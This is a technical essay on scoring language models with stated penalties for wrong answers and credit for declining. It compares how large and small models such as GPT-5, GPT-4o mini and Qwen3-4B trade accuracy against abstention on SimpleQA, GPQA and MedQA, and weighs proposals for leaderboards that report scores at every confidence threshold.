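OpenAI's September 2025 paper proposes putting the scoring rule into the question itself. The rule is the one that Qwen3-4B's trainers tried first: for a stated confidence threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, answering earns on average

$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t},$$

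which is positive exactly when $q$ is above $t$. The penalty is 1 point at $t=0.5$, 3 points at $t=0.75$ and 9 points at $t=0.9$. At $t=0$ there is no penalty and the rule reduces to ordinary accuracy. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 points for $t=0.75$, but that penalty belongs to a threshold of two thirds. The *Nature* version by Kalai and colleagues has the correct figure.)

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Indian entrance exams use them, and the American SAT used to. The newer part of the proposal is to tell the model what the penalty is. If the threshold $t$ is hidden, a model that answers often does best when the penalty is small, and one that often abstains does best when it is large, so the ranking depends on a threshold the model wasn't given. If the threshold is stated, a single model can do best at every $t$ by adjusting how often it answers.

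OpenAI's paper calls the ideal adjustment "behavioral calibration." At every threshold $t$, the model answers the questions it has more than a $t$ chance of getting right and declines the rest. Researchers can test for this by counting right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without extracting a probability from the model.

Kalai and colleagues also describe an equivalent rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for declining. If $t$ is 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Subtracting $t$ from every score and dividing by $1-t$ turns this rule into the first one, so models rank in the same order under both.

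### What a model can earn

Suppose a model answers a share $K$ of the questions, its coverage, and a share $s$ of those answers are right. Its average score over all the questions is

$$S=K\left[s-(1-s)\frac{t}{1-t}\right]=K\,\frac{s-t}{1-t}.$$

A model that declines every question scores 0, so answering beats declining only if the model's accuracy on the questions it answers is above $t$. Below $t$, answering more questions at the same accuracy lowers the score.

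Here are the scores for the thousand-question example, in which the small model would get 10% of all the questions right and the large model 50%.

| | $t=0.5$ | $t=0.75$ | $t=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, version A (10% confidence in every answer) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small, version B (80% confidence in 100 answers, 2.2% in the rest) | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Small, version C (90% confidence in every answer) | −0.8 | −2.6 | −8 |
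| Large, answering only above $t$ | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Large, answering everything | 0 | −1 | −4 |

(At $t=0.9$, a confidence of 90% is exactly at the threshold. The table assumes that version C answers. The large model scores zero whether it answers its 500 confident questions or not.)

Correcting version C's average confidence turns it into version A and raises its score by 0.8 points per question at $t=0.5$. Turning version A into version B requires the model to distinguish the answers that are likely to be right from the rest, which adds only another 0.06. Version A already comes within 0.10 of the best score available to a model with its knowledge, because its average confidence reflects that it is usually wrong. Miscalibration therefore accounts for nearly all the points a small model stands to lose. This is probably the most favourable setting for OpenAI's argument.

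The large model can gain much more from discrimination. If it gave every answer a confidence of 50%, it would be perfectly calibrated and score 0 at all three thresholds. Separating its good answers from its bad ones raises its score to 0.40 at $t=0.5$.

A calibrated model that answers only when its confidence is above the threshold $t$ can't score below zero, whatever the value of $t$, because its answers at each confidence level have an accuracy above $t$. But the model also needs discrimination to earn points on questions it usually gets wrong.

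### Two sets of predictions

The predictions in this table are inferences from the two positions.

| | If small models find it easier to know their limits | If they find it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Small model's score when told $t$ | Falls to about zero as $t$ rises, but not below | Stays below zero unless the model declines almost everything |
| Gap between small and large models | Narrows as $t$ rises | Widens as $t$ rises, if both keep answering |
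| Ranking | Small models can outrank overconfident larger ones | Small models rarely earn a positive score |

A score of zero with almost no coverage is consistent with both sides' predictions. The model may have correctly judged each question too hard for it, or it may have learned to decline whenever the penalty for a mistake looks high.

Coverage at a fixed accuracy distinguishes the two cases better. It is the largest share of questions a model can answer while keeping, say, 80% of its answers right. Version A can't reach 80% on any share of the questions. Version B can reach it on 10% of them, and the large model on about 57%.

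These figures should be adjusted for how much each model knows, since a model with only 100 right answers can answer at most 125 questions at 80% accuracy. Version B reaches 80% of its limit, and the large model reaches 91% of its limit of 625 questions. Shen's certified thresholds measured something similar, also at 80% accuracy, and no model below 7B parameters qualified for a certificate.

### Rescoring models that didn't know the penalty

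When the SimpleQA results in OpenAI's post are rescored at $t=0.5$, where a wrong answer loses one point, gpt-5-thinking-mini gets 0.22 − 0.26 = −0.04 and o4-mini gets 0.24 − 0.75 = −0.51. The newer model does much better, but it still scores below a model that declines every question, which would get 0. About 46% of the answers it gave were right, so it would beat declining every question only at thresholds below about 0.46. However, neither model was given instructions about a penalty, so the result doesn't show how they would respond with such instructions.

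Kalai and colleagues later ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA twice, once with the questions alone and once with the added rule for $t=0$, which tells a model to make its best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Make your best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
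| o4-mini | Make your best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the second run, GPT-5-mini was told to guess, which shows roughly what it gave up by declining. It answered another 61.7% of the questions but got only 5.8% more of the whole set right. So about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had chosen to give. By declining, it avoided 73% of the wrong answers it gave when told to guess and kept 73% of the right ones.

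This is good evidence that the smaller model of a pair can decline mostly questions it would have answered wrongly. The calculation assumes GPT-5-mini would give much the same answers in both runs. OpenAI doesn't publish the model's size, so it may be much larger than a model that runs on a laptop.

On the same test with no instruction, the full GPT-5 got about 49% right and 44% wrong and declined to answer 7%, based on its published scores. Applying the penalties to both models' answers gives the following scores.

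| Model | $t=0.5$ | $t=0.75$ | $t=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | −0.83 | −3.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.05 | −0.46 | −1.7 |

Above a threshold of about 0.59, GPT-5-mini outranks GPT-5, which is consistent with the first column of predictions. But GPT-5's answers were right more often, 53% of the time compared with 43%. GPT-5-mini scores better at high thresholds because it gives fewer answers when answering loses points on average. When both scores are negative, a higher rank may reflect how often a model declines to answer more than how well it can tell which of its answers are right.

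Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, rescored the original SimpleQA results from Wei, Nguyen and colleagues and found a more extreme case. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, got 5.1% of the questions right and declined 75.3%. At a threshold of $t=0.5$ it scores −0.15, ahead of GPT-4o, which got 38.2% right but scores −0.23. At a threshold of two thirds, Haiku comes second of the eight models and o1-preview, the most accurate, comes fifth. Yet Haiku was right on only 21% of the questions it answered, compared with 47% for o1-preview.

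GPT-4o mini comes last at both thresholds, with scores of −0.82 and −1.72, because it answered almost every question and was nearly always wrong. The two small models had similar knowledge but declined to answer at very different rates. Ravikumar also adds a row for a model that always declines, which scores higher than all eight models.

The same happens with the Jais 3 models that declined at least 80% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified. At $t=0.5$, their results give scores from −0.03 for the largest model to −0.19 for the smallest. So a small model that declines nearly every question scores close to zero, but it can still lose points on the few it answers.

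### What happens when models know the penalty?

Kalai and colleagues told four frontier models the threshold. The table compares the models' SimpleQA scores with and without that information, with a 1-point penalty for wrong answers. In the last column, the model answered twice and declined if it judged its two answers inconsistent.

| Model | Not told | Told $t=0.5$ | Told, with consistency check |
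|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

All four models did better when told the penalty, and in all cases but one they declined to answer more often as the threshold rose. They still declined too rarely at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, where their scores were negative, so a small model could beat them without doing well. A simple consistency check improved the results, which shows that the models' answers contained unused information about their mistakes.

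Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested whether smaller models adjust as well. (They are a different group from the one that trained Qwen3-4B to state its confidence.) The test used three pairs of models from 2024, each with a larger and a smaller model from the same developer. The multiple-choice questions came from medical licensing exams (MedQA), MMLU, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

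A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 4 or 8, which set the confidence threshold for answering at 80% or 89%. In the first condition, the prompt mentioned no penalty and offered no way to decline. In the second, it stated the penalty and let the model decline. In the third, which Wu and colleagues call prompt chaining, the model answered, estimated its confidence, and then decided whether to submit the answer, with a separate prompt for each step.

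These are the GPQA scores with a penalty of 8 points. The accuracies come from the scores in the first condition, where the models had to answer every question.

| Model | Accuracy | Not told | Told | Told, three separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | −3.34 | −3.21 | −0.05 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | −4.39 | −4.27 | −0.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | −2.89 | −2.50 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 37% | −4.67 | −4.51 | −3.13 |
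| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | −2.96 | −2.72 | −2.13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | −3.70 | −3.62 | −1.18 |

Simply stating the penalty made little difference. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found much the same with penalties of up to 100 points. The three smaller models should have declined nearly all of these questions and scored about zero, but they scored between −3.6 and −4.5. They also scored lower than their larger partners on all three tests at both penalties.

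The gap grew with the penalty for wrong answers. On GPQA, GPT-4o led GPT-4o mini by 0.53 points at a penalty of 4 and by 1.06 at a penalty of 8. If two models answer every question, the gap between their scores is the difference in their accuracy divided by $1-t$, so it must widen as $t$ rises. These results fit the second column of predictions.

However, the models may have failed for reasons other than poor self-knowledge. In another test, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one cost a point, so declining was the only sensible choice. The models declined 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. When Wu and colleagues replaced the questions with a pure gamble among four boxes under the same rule, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time. They could choose correctly in a simple gamble, but mostly didn't when they also had to answer a question and judge their confidence.

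Models sometimes made the opposite mistake. In one case, a model with 95% confidence declined to answer because the 8-point penalty for a wrong answer seemed too large to risk, although answering would have earned 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points on average.

Separating the steps helped much more than stating the penalty. With three prompts, Gemini 1.5 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on GPQA at both penalties, and GPT-4o mini beat GPT-4o at the lower penalty, scoring −0.44 against −1.12. GPQA has 448 questions, so at a penalty of 8 a model's score has a standard error of about 0.2 if it answers every question. A smaller model can therefore outscore a larger one that answers too readily, though every model still scored below zero on GPQA.

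GPT-4o mini's lead came at least partly from general caution. In another version of the test, the penalty for a wrong answer was only a quarter of the reward for a right one, so answering was worthwhile above 20% confidence. Answering everything was a good policy for the model, which was right 40% of the time. The three-step method lowered its score from 0.25 to 0.12 because it declined many questions it should have attempted.

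GPT-4o's scores suggest a different weakness, which is that its confidence varies too little between questions. With three prompts, it scored −0.05 at a penalty of 8 but −1.12 at a penalty of 4. This would happen if it gave most of its answers a confidence between 80% and 89%, because it would then answer most questions at a penalty of 4 and hardly any at a penalty of 8. A model with such uniform confidence can't gradually answer fewer questions as the penalty rises.

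The smaller models did better on questions they mostly knew. GPT-4o mini got about 80% of MedQA right, so at a penalty of 4 it would score about zero by answering everything. With three prompts it scored 0.27. At its level of accuracy, it could reach that score only if at least 86% of the answers it submitted were right, so its confidence helped identify some of its mistakes. It also gained more from the method than GPT-4o, whose score rose from 0.53 to 0.57.

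This is an exception to the prediction that small models rarely get a positive score. But none of the three tests includes open-ended questions about rare facts, which would match OpenAI's argument more closely.

Better calibration also raised scores directly. Wu and colleagues asked the model for its confidence after showing it either its full reasoning or only the letter it had chosen. Showing only the letter gave a lower ECE, and it led to a higher score in 10 of 12 comparisons. Seeing its own reasoning seems to make a model overconfident.

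### The average over all thresholds

A developer may not know which threshold users will need. One solution is to average over all of them, using the version of the rule that gives $t$ points for declining. (The other version doesn't work, because its penalty grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1.) A model's margin over blanket abstention is then half the reward that trained Qwen3-4B to state its confidence, averaged over the questions:

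$$\text{margin over blanket abstention}=\tfrac12\,(\text{accuracy}-\text{Brier score}).$$

A model therefore beats abstaining on every question, on this average, exactly when its accuracy is higher than its Brier score. Published accuracies and Brier scores are enough to compare models across the whole range of thresholds.

| Model | Margin on hard maths (BeyondAIME) | Margin on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
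| Qwen3-4B, before training | −0.15 | −0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for confidence too | 0.12 | −0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

On hard maths, the trained 4B model outranks the larger, overconfident Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it gets 40% of the problems right and Gemini gets 54%. The 4B model needed training to earn a positive margin, since its margin was well below zero before.

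On SimpleQA, the trained model still scores below zero, while both larger models score above zero. At $t=0.5$ alone, its score works out to about −0.40. If it had always stated its overall success rate of 5.8%, its margin would have been about 0.002. The negative score counts against the prediction that a small model's score won't fall below zero.

The average gives equal weight to every threshold, so it partly rewards answering when mistakes lose few points. A hospital that cares only about thresholds above 0.9 would learn little from the average and would do better to look at the individual scores.

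### Should leaderboards report scores at every threshold?

Most leaderboards still don't deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Ravikumar proposes replacing the single accuracy figure with a set of scores across the full range of thresholds. Leaderboards would also report how often each model declines to answer each type of question and how well calibrated it is.

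Any scoring rule with one reward each for right, wrong and declined answers is equivalent to some value of $t$, as long as a right answer earns the most and a wrong one never earns more than declining. Scores across all thresholds therefore cover every such rule. They also show the threshold at which a model's score reaches zero and it stops being worth consulting.

If the prompt doesn't give the threshold, though, these scores add no information beyond the shares of right, wrong and declined answers. The model's answers don't change with the threshold, and its score is the number of right answers minus the penalty times the number of wrong ones. Ravikumar acknowledges that this only rescores the model. To test for behavioral calibration, researchers have to run the model again with each threshold in the prompt, or collect a confidence level for every answer.

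One objection is that the reform may be unnecessary, because developers have already trained models to decline more often without it. Ravikumar replies that such training reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, citing AbstentionBench, where additional training in reasoning made models worse at declining. He would drop his claim that new scoring is necessary if training alone brought the error rate below 10% on a suitable abstention test. OpenAI's two mini models give the objection some support, since o4-mini declined 3% of SimpleQA questions and GPT-5-mini declined 63%, even though accuracy was still the usual headline figure.

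Stated thresholds are also artificial because, as Kalai and colleagues accept, users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. A test with a hidden but appropriate penalty could measure whether a model is more cautious with a question about an elevator's weight limit than with one about an acronym. Stating $t$ removes that judgment from the test and adds a small expected-value calculation, which the models of 2024 handled badly. A small model might fail at that calculation even if its confidence were quite a good guide to which answers were doubtful. Software could avoid this problem by comparing the model's stated confidence with $t$, as in the 4B model's training.

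Errors in the answer key can lower scores sharply at high thresholds. Ravikumar cites an audit that found faults in 6.49% of MMLU's questions. A perfect model that answered everything would score only 0.35 at $t=0.9$ if the grader marked it wrong on every faulty question, while a model that declined everything would lose no points. Because faulty questions hurt models that answer often, they could make the gap between large and small models appear to narrow as $t$ rises, even if the models' self-knowledge did not explain the change.

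The format could put small models at a disadvantage too. Many of them are open models that researchers evaluate with a fixed prompt, while companies can train their own models to decline in whatever format a leaderboard expects. Ravikumar suggests that the benchmark supply a prompt that lets every model decline. His proposal covers only questions with short, definite answers. In a long report or conversation, a model may be right about some claims and wrong about others, and there is no agreed way to score a partial "I don't know".

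Even a correct decision to decline can leave some users worse off. Ravikumar gives the example of a model that declines medical questions in Swahili because it can't answer them reliably. Declining rightly scores higher than giving false answers, but an overall score hides that Swahili speakers get less help. It would also hide this for Māori speakers using OpenAI's small model that knows no Māori, which would score zero on Māori questions at every threshold. Ravikumar recommends reporting the share of questions declined and the accuracy of the remaining answers for each language, on questions of similar difficulty, to show whether a model declines because it lacks the knowledge or because it is more cautious with some groups of users.
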